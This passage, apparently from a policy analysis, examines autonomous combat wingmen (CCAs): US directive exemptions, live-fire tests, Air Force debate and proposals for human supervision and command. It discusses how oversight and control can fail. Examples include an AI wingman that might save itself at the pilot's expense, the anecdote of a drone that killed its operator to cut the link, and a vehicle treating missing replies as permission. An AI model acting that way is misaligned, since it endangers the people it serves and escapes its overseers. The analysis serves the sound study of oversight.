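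Scharre also noticed that the clause for uncrewed vehicles is broader than the one for crewed vehicles, because it omits the words about time-critical or saturation attacks. This has an odd result in the mission towards the defended coast. If the battery fires at the pilot's jet, the exemption covers a wingman that shoots down the missile, but probably not one that attacks the battery, because that is not an interception. If the battery fires at the wingman, the exemption seems to cover both responses. A wingman designed to destroy the battery might therefore need a senior review if the aim is to protect the pilot, but not if the aim is to protect the wingman itself.

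"Defending" is also a loose word without those limits. An official could argue that a wingman defends itself by destroying every missile site along its route before any has fired. That would turn an exemption for self-protection into one for an offensive campaign. The directive includes some checks against this. The acquisition system must have a record of why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. The working group can advise on doubtful cases, but only if a service asks. Commanders in the field need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption.

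This exemption does not cover an unsupervised wingman, even if it fires only to save itself. An exempt wingman must still pass its tests and legal review. The exemption also does not give anyone permission to shoot. In peacetime, that permission depends on the law of self-defence, which is disputed.

### Three designs

The directive treats a wingman quite differently depending on what its pilot has to do before it fires.

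| Design | Class | Senior review | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot approves each shot | Semi-autonomous | Not needed, if the aircraft has no autonomous mode | May attack only targets the pilot has already selected |
| The pilot can veto a shot | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not needed for defence against equipment, within the exemptions; needed for other attacks | Must hold its fire, on the stricter reading |
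| The aircraft fires alone when attacked | Autonomous, unsupervised | Needed before development and again before fielding | May keep firing within the limits its commander set |

If the pilot must approve each shot, the wingman can evade and jam on its own when the coastal radar locks on, but it cannot fire until the pilot agrees. The directive does not require the Pentagon's leaders to review such an aircraft. That is reasonable if the pilot really chooses the targets, but less so if the pilot presses "approve" out of habit. The directive's classes do not account for how carefully people use their authority. It comes closest to addressing this by requiring that operators be trained and given a readable display.

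If the pilot has a veto, whether the wingman is exempt from the review depends on what else it can do. A wingman that waits for approval before attacking but defends itself under supervision could plausibly avoid the review, because each of its uses falls under an exemption. If it can also hunt for enemy aircraft by itself, it needs the review even when the pilot is watching.

The directive requires two approvals for an aircraft that fires on its own when attacked, but does not forbid it. A developer could try to avoid the review by adding a button that lets the pilot cancel an attack. If the wingman fires two seconds after warning the pilot, and the pilot needs six seconds to notice the warning and cancel, the button would never stop the first missile. This shouldn't count as supervision under the directive's definition, which requires that the operator be able to intervene before unacceptable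 damage occurs. But the directive sets no minimum time, and the service that wants the aircraft would be the first to judge whether two seconds is enough.

### The Red Cross's proposal and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants limits that governments could not waive for themselves. In May 2021 it called for new, legally binding international rules. These would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the targets, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, for instance by allowing them only where there are no civilians. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

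A supervised wingman that shot down missiles over open sea could meet these conditions. One that fired on its own when attacked could not, because nobody would be supervising it. The Pentagon's reviewers could approve the unsupervised aircraft, and also a weapon that targets people. The two standards differ less on the crew of a radar, because a rule against targeting people does not clearly protect people inside what the weapon recognises as military equipment.

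The ban on unpredictable weapons could affect wingmen trained by reinforcement learning, but it covers the effects of force, not every movement of the aircraft. The strange evasive turn in the Have Remy flights would therefore not make a wingman unlawful, though a learned policy for deciding when to shoot might if its developers could not explain what triggered it.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention that restricts particular conventional weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement for a conference of the convention's members scheduled for November 2026, but it has not settled whether the agreement would be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross jointly asked states to conclude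 a treaty by 2026, but by the end of that year there was none.

Many governments support rules on autonomous weapons, although there is no treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, voted 166 to 3 for further talks. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the expert group in September 2025. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the American wording, while British documents use both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control". Even if governments agreed on one of these phrases, they could still disagree about whether a two-second veto satisfies it.

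### The case for a flexible standard

Defenders of the American approach reply that one rule cannot suit every weapon. If 20 missiles approach a ship within 40 seconds and an operator must approve each interception, the operator has two seconds for each. A rule strict enough for a drone hunting people in a city would leave the crew too little time to defend the ship. Kahn adds that outright bans tend not to distinguish between technologies. They can fail to cover the most common military uses of autonomy and leave loopholes for governments that want to develop autonomous weapons.

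In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to point to the same enemy. He authorised the snipers and machine-gun team to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Drawing on this experience, he opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat, where he thinks software's calculations cannot replace judgement. He accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor.

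That distinction favours a wingman that fights other aircraft over one that fires at a coastal radar, which may stand beside a village. But people and machines can also misidentify aircraft, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they shot down an airliner.

The Red Cross's proposal is fairly flexible, since most of its limits vary with the target and the surroundings. The Red Cross and the Pentagon disagree mainly about whether any design should be off limits, and whether a government should be able to change the rules when it finds them inconvenient. I think the defenders are right that the ship and the city drone need different rules, but this doesn't show that those rules should be optional. Losing flexibility would matter most under jamming. If a wingman may fire only while a person can stop it, an enemy who cuts the link also stops it from shooting back, leaving it to rely on evasion.

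## Who flies and who fires in the wingmen now being tested

The US Air Force has promised more restraint than the directive requires. In a July 2026 statement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, it pledged that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". Only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. Software may do nearly everything else, and the 2026 tests have begun to show how that works in the air. Most of the public evidence comes from the Air Force or from companies that sell it aircraft and software.

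### Flight software, mission software and the people in command

A CCA runs two kinds of software. The flight software keeps the aircraft stable and moves its control surfaces, so it has to suit the particular airframe. The mission software receives a human's order, such as to guard a patrol point, and determines how to carry it out. If it selects a hard left turn, it sends the request to the flight software, which makes the turn as that airframe allows.

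The Air Force owns the standard that connects the two kinds of software, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes it as a set of standard interfaces and reference code, with a kit for companies that write mission software. The aircraft's maker has to get both kinds of software working together. Since every airframe is supposed to accept requests in the same form, the Air Force can move mission software from one to another without rewriting it from scratch.

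The main reason for this is commercial. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the U.S. Air Force's fighter programmes, said in the service's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that the standard keeps it from being locked into a single supplier. By February 2026, software from RTX Collins was flying General Atomics' YFQ-42, and software from Shield AI was flying Anduril's YFQ-44.

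Later that month, one YFQ-44A changed mission software in flight. In a press release carried by ASDNews, *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026), Anduril says the aircraft flew to a set point and handed over to Shield AI's program, Hivemind, for a series of tests. It then switched to Anduril's program, Lattice, and repeated them. Anduril says that Hivemind performed as expected but gives no measurements. The flight showed that the swap works, but not whether the two programs chose the same manoeuvres, which matters more to a pilot flying nearby.

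A pilot who has learned to trust "the YFQ-44A" may therefore be trusting the wrong thing, because any habit of evading early or staying under fire comes mostly from the mission software. Two aircraft that look identical could behave differently when a radar locks on. The same software could also perform differently on a new airframe. An evasive turn that Hivemind learned on an agile aircraft might come too late on one that turns more slowly.

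In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production, as the FQ-42 and FQ-44. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes the software as "sold separately". Six companies may compete to supply it, and three (Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI) are funded for the first of two six-month contests. The Air Force expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only if users are satisfied with the software.

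That payment rule gives pilots some influence over how wingmen behave, because a pilot whose wingman abandoned them could mark the software down. But nobody fires at the wingmen in peacetime, so unless the contests convincingly simulate missile attacks, a company could earn its full fee with software that flies well but would abandon the pilot when the first real missile was fired.

The U.S. Air Force briefing on CCAs also divides human control among several roles. Maintenance crews launch the aircraft, air traffic control or monitored software handles it near the airfield, and command centres track it worldwide. During the mission, several kinds of aircraft or command post may give it tactical orders. A wingman could thus answer to four or five people in one flight, and all of them would need to know who holds weapon release authority at each moment.

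### A real launch at a target that did not exist

Preparations for the first American shot began in February 2026, when a YFQ-44A flew with an inert missile so that engineers could see how the aircraft handled. Further tests checked the data link between the aircraft and the weapon. In July a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120, a missile for use beyond visual range, over the Mojave Desert in California. The missile was inert and the target digital, according to an Air Force spokesperson cited in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). An inert missile normally has no explosive warhead, and because the target was digital, there was nothing in the air to hit.

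*YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) gives Anduril's account of the sequence. The software took in a target track, a running record of a target's position and movement. An operator then told the aircraft to engage that target, and it fired. So a human chose the target and ordered the attack. The test could show that the order reached the aircraft and that the missile left it safely, but not whether a YFQ-44A can find an enemy for itself, tell it from an airliner or hit it.

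Gen. Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the tests had confirmed that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The same U.S. Air Force statement includes the pledge that a human decides on every release. Both can be true if the pilot picks one target and the software only chooses when to fire. But they are hard to reconcile if the pilot is allowed to set parameters such as "any hostile aircraft inside this area", because the software would then pick the target, which makes the wingman an autonomous weapon under the directive.

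Even with a single target, the pilot's decision can be out of date by the time the wingman fires. If the wingman takes a minute to reach a good firing position after the pilot approves an attack, a target fighter flying at 250 metres a second will have covered 15 kilometres. The software has to keep following it throughout, possibly past other aircraft that look the same on radar. Although the pilot approved the shot, it depends on the software whether the missile goes to the aircraft the pilot had in mind.

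### From flying alongside to taking orders

The Air Force practised with an older drone before any fighter pilot commanded a CCA in flight. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger to manoeuvre, fly to new waypoints, patrol and attack simulated threats, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). The CCAs' makers were still leading tests of those aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reported that the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use the aircraft, would soon take over.

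That unit took CCAs to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) explains that the exercise practised Agile Combat Employment (ACE), the Air Force's plan for operating from scattered bases. It is unrelated to DARPA's dogfighting programme, also called ACE. The wingmen flew with crewed aircraft in the local airspace and took part in simulated scenarios. The Air Force said the unit's repeated flights had demonstrated the aircraft's reliability and extended range.

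A YFQ-44A also flew in formation with F-35s that month. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) presents the flights as a step towards teaming. A week later, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the other CCA had flown with Air Force fighters, an F-35A and an F-15E. The fighter pilots did not control the wingman in either case, so we can learn little about command from these flights. The flights could still help pilots get used to having an uncrewed jet close by.

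An F-22 pilot gave the first orders to a single YFQ-44A in early October. The Air Force described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives" (quoted in D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The YFQ-44A's software chose how to fly the manoeuvres and carry out the simulated combat tasks. The Air Force has chosen the F-22 as the first fighter to work with CCAs and is considering F-16s, F-35s and F-15s for later.

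This is the closest public test to the mission towards the defended coast, though it had half as many wingmen and no real enemy. It shows that a pilot in a single-seat fighter can give a CCA a broad order in flight and that the CCA can act on it. The Air Force has not published how much of the pilot's attention this took, whether the pilot had to correct the CCA, or whether the CCA did anything as surprising as what Greg Search describes from his own flights with CCAs.

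In November several CCAs flew together for the first time. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Hivemind flew them in a multi-aircraft formation and used tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Software that manages a formation has to make choices that don't arise with a lone wingman, such as which aircraft goes forward and which hangs back. It is unclear what a human ordered during the flight or whether the opponents were real aircraft, since a formation can practise such tactics against simulated ones.

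A large exercise would be a harder test, because crews who had not helped develop the aircraft would have to fit it into their own plans. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that CCAs would join one called Emerald Flag. The Air Force does not appear to have published the exercise's results by early December.

### Who authorised the Australian and Turkish shots

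Australia and Turkey had both fired missiles from uncrewed jets at real target drones before the American launch.

| Aircraft | What found the target | Who authorised the shot | Missile and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma (Turkey), November 2025 | Its own radar | Unclear | Live missile, jet-powered target drone |
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia), December 2025 | A crewed F/A-18F fighter | An operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft | Live missile, jet-powered target drone |
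| YFQ-44A (United States), July 2026 | A track supplied to its software | An operator | Inert missile, digital target |

The Australian test is the better documented of the first two. Boeing built the MQ-28 for the Royal Australian Air Force, and on 8 December 2025 one flew from the Woomera range in South Australia. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reports that its missile destroyed an Australian-made Phoenix drone. Once the MQ-28 was airborne, one of the operators aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a powerful radar, took "custodianship" of it and became responsible for its safety and for the attack.

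Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* reports that the F/A-18F then identified and tracked the target and shared the data with the other two aircraft. The MQ-28 adjusted its own position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired. Boeing describes this as the first time an autonomous aircraft completed an air-to-air engagement with an AIM-120. "Autonomous" accurately describes the aircraft's flying, but people found the target and decided to shoot at it.

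Putting the authority aboard an E-7A avoids one of the main objections to autonomous wingmen, that a fighter pilot would have to supervise them while dodging missiles. An operator at a console in a large aircraft well behind the fighting has more time to check a target. But the radio link is longer, which gives an enemy more opportunity to jam it, and the operator is further from the crew whose lives depend on the wingman.

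The team went from the idea of the shot to firing in nine months, according to an Australian Department of Defence (2025) account. That is quick for a new combination of aircraft and missile, and it was possible partly because everyone in the tightly controlled trial knew that the drone was a target and when it would appear.

Turkey's aircraft did more of the work itself. On 29 November 2025, the fifth prototype of Baykar's Kızılelma hit a fast jet-powered drone with a Turkish Gökdoğan missile off Sinop on the Black Sea (Yaylali, *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile*). The aircraft's Murad radar detected and tracked the target, and the aircraft then fired, according to Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing*. The result comes from an announcement by Baykar and the Turkish defence ministry (C4ISRNET,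 2025).

That sequence doesn't show whether the aircraft or a person decided to shoot. For a first live shot, it seems likely that an operator on the ground watched the radar picture and gave the order. Five F-16s took part, one as a safety chase plane, according to TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile*. The others flew in formation with the Kızılelma to demonstrate teamwork, but there is no sign that their pilots directed the attack.

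Ten days before the live shot was announced, Baykar's *Historic Trial for Bayraktar KIZILELMA* (2025) reported that the aircraft had locked on to a crewed F-16 and scored a hit with a simulated missile. A real fighter reflects radar much as an enemy would, so it tested the radar more realistically than a target drone would. The hit would mean much more if the F-16 was trying to escape.

### China's wingmen

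China is developing similar aircraft, but most of the public evidence comes from displays. A Chinese state company showed a wingman called the FH-97A at the Zhuhai air show in 2022, and the military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included several large uncrewed combat aircraft. Such displays show an aircraft's size and shape, and sometimes its intended role, but not whether its software works in combat, who would approve a shot or what it does when it loses its link.

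China does not appear to have announced a live missile shot like the Australian or Turkish one. It may not have made one, or it may have kept the result secret, and outsiders have little way to tell which. A US commander planning for an encounter between American and Chinese wingmen would have to guess whether a Chinese aircraft that turned towards an American one was following a human's order.

### What developers and officials say about survival

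American officials and companies often promise "survivability", usually without saying whose. The U.S. Air Force announcement of the production contracts says CCAs will extend the survivability of crewed fighters. In a post for Shield AI, Bradley (2026), a retired F-16 pilot, lists survivability, low cost and large numbers among the things the wingmen themselves provide. These are sales arguments unsupported by test results.

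The two meanings can conflict, because a wingman that draws a missile away from a pilot protects the pilot by putting itself at greater risk. The Air Force's briefing calls CCAs "risk-tolerant platforms", which suggests that the pilot's survival comes first, but the phrase doesn't specify what counts as a loss in the mission software. Neither Anduril nor Shield AI appears to have published a reward function for its CCA software or any rule for how long an aircraft should stay on its task under fire.

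Almost as little is publicly known about defensive manoeuvres. The best public evidence still comes from the Have Remy flights, whose agents had no other aircraft to protect. The published CCA tests have concerned handling, orders, formation flying and weapons, and no published result involves a CCA that had to choose between dodging a missile and covering a fighter.

The June announcement gives neither a price per aircraft nor expected losses, although the case for risking these aircraft depends on both. If the Air Force had 150 CCAs and lost 5 per cent of those remaining each day, it would have 73 after two weeks. At 1 per cent a day, it would still have 130. If factories could not replace losses at the higher rate, a commander would have a strong reason to pull the wingmen back, despite the language in the slides about tolerating risk.

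The programme has already shown some tolerance for mishaps in peacetime. The U.S. Air Force briefing lists having "continued despite mishap" among the programme's lessons so far. Accepting damage to a prototype during testing is easier than accepting heavy losses in war, when every missing wingman disrupts a plan that relied on it.

Officials have been clearest about what happens when a CCA loses communications. In September 2024, then Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said it would return to base by default, which would take it "out of the fight". The Air Force does not appear to have announced a different default since.

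In the mission towards the coast, that rule would make the jamming wingman turn for home as soon as the link failed, and the radar could then find the pilot. The rule was presumably meant to prevent an unsupervised aircraft from doing harm, but it would leave the pilot as exposed as if the wingman had learned to abandon the mission. The pilot would at least know the rule beforehand and could plan for it, which is harder with behaviour that an agent learned in training.

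### The dispute inside the Air Force

In the summer of 2025, *Ready, Fire, Aim*, by four serving Air Force officers (Browne, Harp and colleagues), argued with unusual bluntness that the service was planning its future around autonomy that did not exist. It cited Kendall's remark as part of its evidence. Three of the officers had studied at the Test Pilot School, home of the X-62A. One, Brent Maggard, was chief pilot for developmental testing of the F-22, the fighter now chosen to lead the wingmen.

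They accept that autonomous wingmen would be worth having if they worked. Cheap aircraft could distract the enemy or absorb its missiles, and a skill learned by one could be copied to all the others, whereas each human pilot takes years to train. But they object that the Air Force has mistaken success in artificial conditions for progress towards such aircraft.

Browne and colleagues' first argument concerns perception. In combat, displays can show friendly aircraft as enemies, show aircraft that are not there and miss aircraft that are. A good pilot notices that the picture makes no sense and looks for better information. The winning agent in AlphaDogfight never faced this problem, because the simulator gave it its opponent's exact position. Browne and colleagues say the X-62A had similar help in its dogfights, because the opposing aircraft continuously transmitted its own position to it.

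The officers also found that the Air Force had exaggerated the AI's role in Kendall's ride in the X-62A. The Air Force said in a press release that nobody had touched the controls during the entire flight, but the AI had flown only parts of it and could not take off, travel to the practice area or land. The press office corrected the claim when the officers asked about it. Kendall had said he had seen enough to trust the AI with weapons, but he was relying on an even narrower demonstration than the public had been told.

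Training data is the next difficulty. The last two documented American victories over crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017, so there are hardly any real fights to learn from. Simulators can generate millions, but only with the weapons and tactics that their designers know about. Small changes in conditions can make software much less accurate. Browne and colleagues cite software for detecting breast cancer whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 per cent when researchers moved it to another hospital. In war, an enemy would deliberately make bigger changes.

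An enemy can also deceive the software. In one study, attackers who didn't know how a program for recognising vehicles in radar images worked still caused it to misclassify military vehicles up to 64 per cent of the time. In another test, US Marines got past a DARPA surveillance system by hiding in a cardboard box and turning somersaults. Software deceived in this way often assigns high confidence to its mistakes.

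Keeping the decision to fire with a human gives some protection against deception. At Woomera, the crewed F/A-18F found the target, so false information aboard the MQ-28 would not by itself have caused a bad shot. But human approval doesn't stop an enemy from deceiving a wingman about its own safety. An enemy who learned which signals make the aircraft evade could make it break off by transmitting them instead of firing a missile.

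Browne and colleagues are less convincing when they call these problems nearly insurmountable. They rely heavily on self-driving cars and say that companies such as Waymo had yet to succeed with fully autonomous vehicles, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in several American cities. They also say that the most advanced algorithms can only "regurgitate training data", which is no longer a fair description of the best general-purpose AI, even if it still fits some agents trained to fly in a simulator.

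Tests since the article have also begun to address perception. The HAVE HEAT intercepts used live infrared data, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated inputs (DefenseScoop, 2026). Kızılelma found its target with its own radar. Both cases involved a known target in simple conditions, which is much easier than telling friends from enemies under jamming, but they weaken the complaint that developers avoid real sensors altogether.

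The officers' criticism of human control has held up better. In early 2023, they recall, senior leaders wanted CCAs to operate "untethered", with enough autonomy to fight through jamming. By late 2024 the same aircraft had to stay under tight control and within line of sight of the controlling aircraft. Browne and colleagues call this tethering. It makes supervision possible but removes the ability to fight without a link, a large part of the reason for wanting autonomy. They doubt that the studies behind the programme's planned size were redone when the assumption changed.

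Tethering also makes the pilot a better target, and each extra wingman increases the effect, even though wingmen are bought to keep the pilot safe. Suppose a missile has a 60 per cent chance of destroying a wingman. If wingmen go home when their pilot is shot down, shooting down a fighter with four of them removes five aircraft from the battle. An enemy who only wants to remove as many aircraft as possible should therefore aim at the fighter if the chance of hitting it is above 12 per cent (0.6 divided by 5). With two wingmen, the figure is 20 per cent.

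The Air Force's plan for several controllers would reduce that incentive. If another aircraft took over all four wingmen three times out of four, shooting down the pilot would remove two aircraft on average, and the figure would rise to 30 per cent. That depends on handing over control quickly under jamming. The October flight involved one fighter and one wingman and did not test this.

Browne and colleagues wanted the Air Force to keep autonomous aircraft in development until they had proved able to handle deception and poor information. In the meantime, they wanted it to buy only enough early CCAs for experiments and to spend more on data links, crewed fighters and better controls for pilots. The Air Force instead ordered production a year after the article, and it still intends to field about 1,000 aircraft. In its briefing, it says that "schedule is sacred" and that it expects concurrency,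 meaning it will build the aircraft while still testing them.

That gamble is less risky because the software is separate from the airframe. If Hivemind or Lattice performs poorly, the Air Force can keep the aircraft and license another company's program. Switching would help little if every company's software were vulnerable to the same deceptions, which could happen because several of the candidates were probably trained on the same kinds of simulation.

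## Proposals for supervising an aircraft that surprises its commander

A pilot who gives a wingman only broad orders, as the F-22 pilot did in October, will sometimes see it do something that nobody ordered. Because the software chooses the manoeuvres, the pilot has to work out whether an unexpected turn is normal operation or a fault.

Maj. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, faced this problem in autumn 2025. He was supervising a YFQ-42A, ready to take over from its agent. The agent had to hold a set height and speed and choose its turns to stay inside an area on the map, which an ordinary autopilot could do by following fixed rules. It made what Search calls an "inappropriate turn", so he ordered it onto a heading the team had planned beforehand. Otherwise its next turn might have caused a collision.

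After a single keystroke, Search went from being a pilot to a role he compares to a dog handler's. When a dog does something unexpected, its handler has to consider whether it has noticed something, and Search argues that an agent that acts unexpectedly may also be right.

His own flight is weak support for that argument, because he was right to correct the turn. He doesn't describe a surprise in flight that turned out better than his own plan. Falco's head-on gun attacks are better evidence, though they happened only in a simulator.

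A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new, high-performance design for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

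### A manual for judging surprises

Search wants the Air Force to write an "agent manual" for supervising agents, whatever aircraft they fly. The service already has manuals of this kind for flight testing and for evacuating patients by air. Its combat command has drafted three volumes on flying CCAs, which Search has reviewed. He found nothing in the existing guidance on how an operator can tell clever but unexpected behavior from a malfunction.

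He considers and rejects three easier solutions. Senior leaders could tell units how to use the aircraft, but he thinks the crews who fight should decide what is useful. Aircraft manuals could advise crews to "expect the unexpected", which is too vague to help. The Pentagon could amend its directive on autonomous weapons, but details about individual tasks don't belong there.

The manual would rank tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard they are for a person. If one corner of a wingman's rectangular patrol area became unavailable, a human pilot would barely notice, but an agent trained only on rectangles might cut across the area in a way nobody expected. An agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangle might adapt more easily to a different mission than to the same mission in an odd-shaped area. Operators would therefore compare the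 day's conditions with those the agent trained in.

The manual would also give reliability as probabilities. Simulators would supply a "heatmap" showing how dependably the agent performs each task, and operators would adjust it for differences between training and combat, such as poorer sensor data. Search admits that this won't be easy, noting that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would still fail if the latest update contained a bug.

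Few test flights and frequent software changes, as with the X-62A, would make the probabilities even less certain. An agent manual that applies to every airframe would also not cover an error about one airframe's weight, as in the April crash, and the pilot would see only that the aircraft was behaving strangely.

The remaining input is the operator's spare attention. People often ask Search how many drones one operator can fly at once. The answer is one if he is landing it with a joystick, but it could be hundreds if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage one command every five minutes. Search would rate a task as more difficult when it needs more commands than the operator has time to give.

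He also wants the manual to state what operators are responsible for as conditions change. This matters because a pilot may follow the printed probability and still lose an aircraft. He does not propose who should be responsible in that case.

### Handlers instead of users

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) builds on the comparison with dogs and argues that soldiers should think of themselves as "handlers" of opaque AI systems, whose reasoning people cannot follow. He rejects "users" and "deployers" because they suggest a tool that does the same thing every time, like a hammer. He also rejects comparing the machine to a child soldier, because that carries too many moral associations, and comparing the human-machine team to a centaur, because that makes the machine seem like part of the person.

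Wood thinks a handler needs to be familiar enough with a system to know which situations make it go wrong, but doesn't need to follow its calculations. Similarly, a dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Training matters as much as design. When told to fetch, a hunting retriever runs straight for the object, while a guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Two mission programs could differ in the same way when a pilot orders them to hold a post under fire.

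Handlers would get this familiarity by working with the system from its training onwards. They would see its training data and its mistakes, and try to trick or "break" it. After a mission they would help technicians find faults, and they would have a say in any retraining. That is a lot to ask of a fighter pilot, who already has their own aircraft to master. It would be easier for a specialist at a console, such as an operator aboard the Australian E-7A.

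Wood makes the handler responsible for what the system does, just as a dog handler is responsible for the decision to remove the muzzle. An officer may order an attack, but the handler must refuse to use the system if it would endanger too many civilians. Investigators can then identify who is responsible. Holding the handler responsible is fair only if the handler had the training and influence that Wood describes, and control of a wingman may pass between four or five people in one flight. A pilot who took over ten minutes ago would be responsible for the actions of a system that someone else had trained.

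Wood follows the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in dividing trust into trust that something is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. A weapon that often holds back to spare civilians may be less reliable at destroying targets but more ethical. Wood doubts that a machine could be sincere, but he still calls such systems teammates because he thinks handlers should treat them as collaborators, even though they aren't moral agents.

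Wood acknowledges that this attitude carries its own risk. He cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. A pilot with the same attachment might protect a wingman that the air force bought to be risked. Wood suggests pairing each handler with a program that can move between aircraft, so that the handler keeps the same partner when an aircraft is lost.

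The comparison with dogs also does not hold when software fails, because every aircraft running the same program may share an error or be deceived in the same way, whereas a frightened dog makes its own mistake. Wood presents the proposal as a sketch and leaves the testing to others.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and two colleagues in Australia (2026) propose changing the human's role. They define "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, which governments and campaigners have discussed for years, as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. They object that such oversight gives an enemy a radio link to attack and slows decisions that autonomy is meant to speed up.

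Their alternative comes from mission command, a practice that began in the Prussian army. A commander states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the subordinate chooses the method. Hepworth and colleagues credit the researcher Kate Devitt with introducing the term "meaningful human command" in 2023. Devitt's version relied on detailed instructions set in advance, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

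Hepworth and colleagues imagine a commander sending a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure rises above normal limits, and must report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. Before setting off, it repeats the mission and its limits back to the commander.

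Dry ground soon throws up more dust than expected, so the vehicle slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not arrive. It takes the detour at once, and the commander approves it partway through.

Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success because the vehicle served the commander's purpose when the plan failed. The example also exposes the proposal's hardest problem, which is what the vehicle should do when nobody answers. The order set a point at which it had to report but didn't cover this case, and the vehicle treated silence as permission. That is reasonable with a wounded soldier aboard, but in the story of the drone that killed its operator, the same rule let the machine gain permission by cutting the link.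 A commander would have to specify which limits the machine may exceed when communications fail and which it may never exceed.

The commander must know what the system can do and where it becomes unreliable. Developers must first test and certify it for the mission, and commanders must then practise giving it orders in realistic exercises. The commander who set the system's purpose and limits remains responsible, within the unit's ordinary chain of command. Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no gap in responsibility, because people always make the decisions that lead to a system's use. But identifying those people doesn't settle how to divide the blame between a commander who set poor limits and an engineer whose software failed to stay within the limits it was given.

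They reject mutual trust, a principle of mission command among people, because a vehicle cannot trust its commander. They replace it with one-way confidence that the machine will perform within defined limits. Like Wood, they still call robots teammates, but they warn against reading feelings into the machines' behaviour. In one of their examples, a supply vehicle keeps following a platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, and the soldiers might take this for affection.

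### Five seconds to judge a turn

Suppose a wingman jamming enemy radars beside a pilot's fighter suddenly turns away, and the pilot has five seconds to respond. In that time, a 5 g level turn at 250 metres a second would turn the wingman about 55 degrees and carry it some 550 metres sideways.

| Reason for the turn | What the pilot should do | What the display would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| It is dodging a missile | Leave it alone and expect a short gap in cover | The missile's position, and when the wingman expects to return |
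| It is drawing fire away from the pilot | Leave it alone and use the time | Which aircraft the missile is following |
| It is saving itself at the pilot's expense | Order it back, or turn away and use the fighter's own jammer | That jamming has stopped and the wingman has no plan to return |
| It is malfunctioning | Send it to a safe heading and keep clear | A fault, ideally one that another aircraft can confirm |

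The first few seconds could look the same in all four cases. In testing, Search's instinct was to order a safe heading. That would suit a malfunction, but it could keep a wingman flying straight while a missile closed in.

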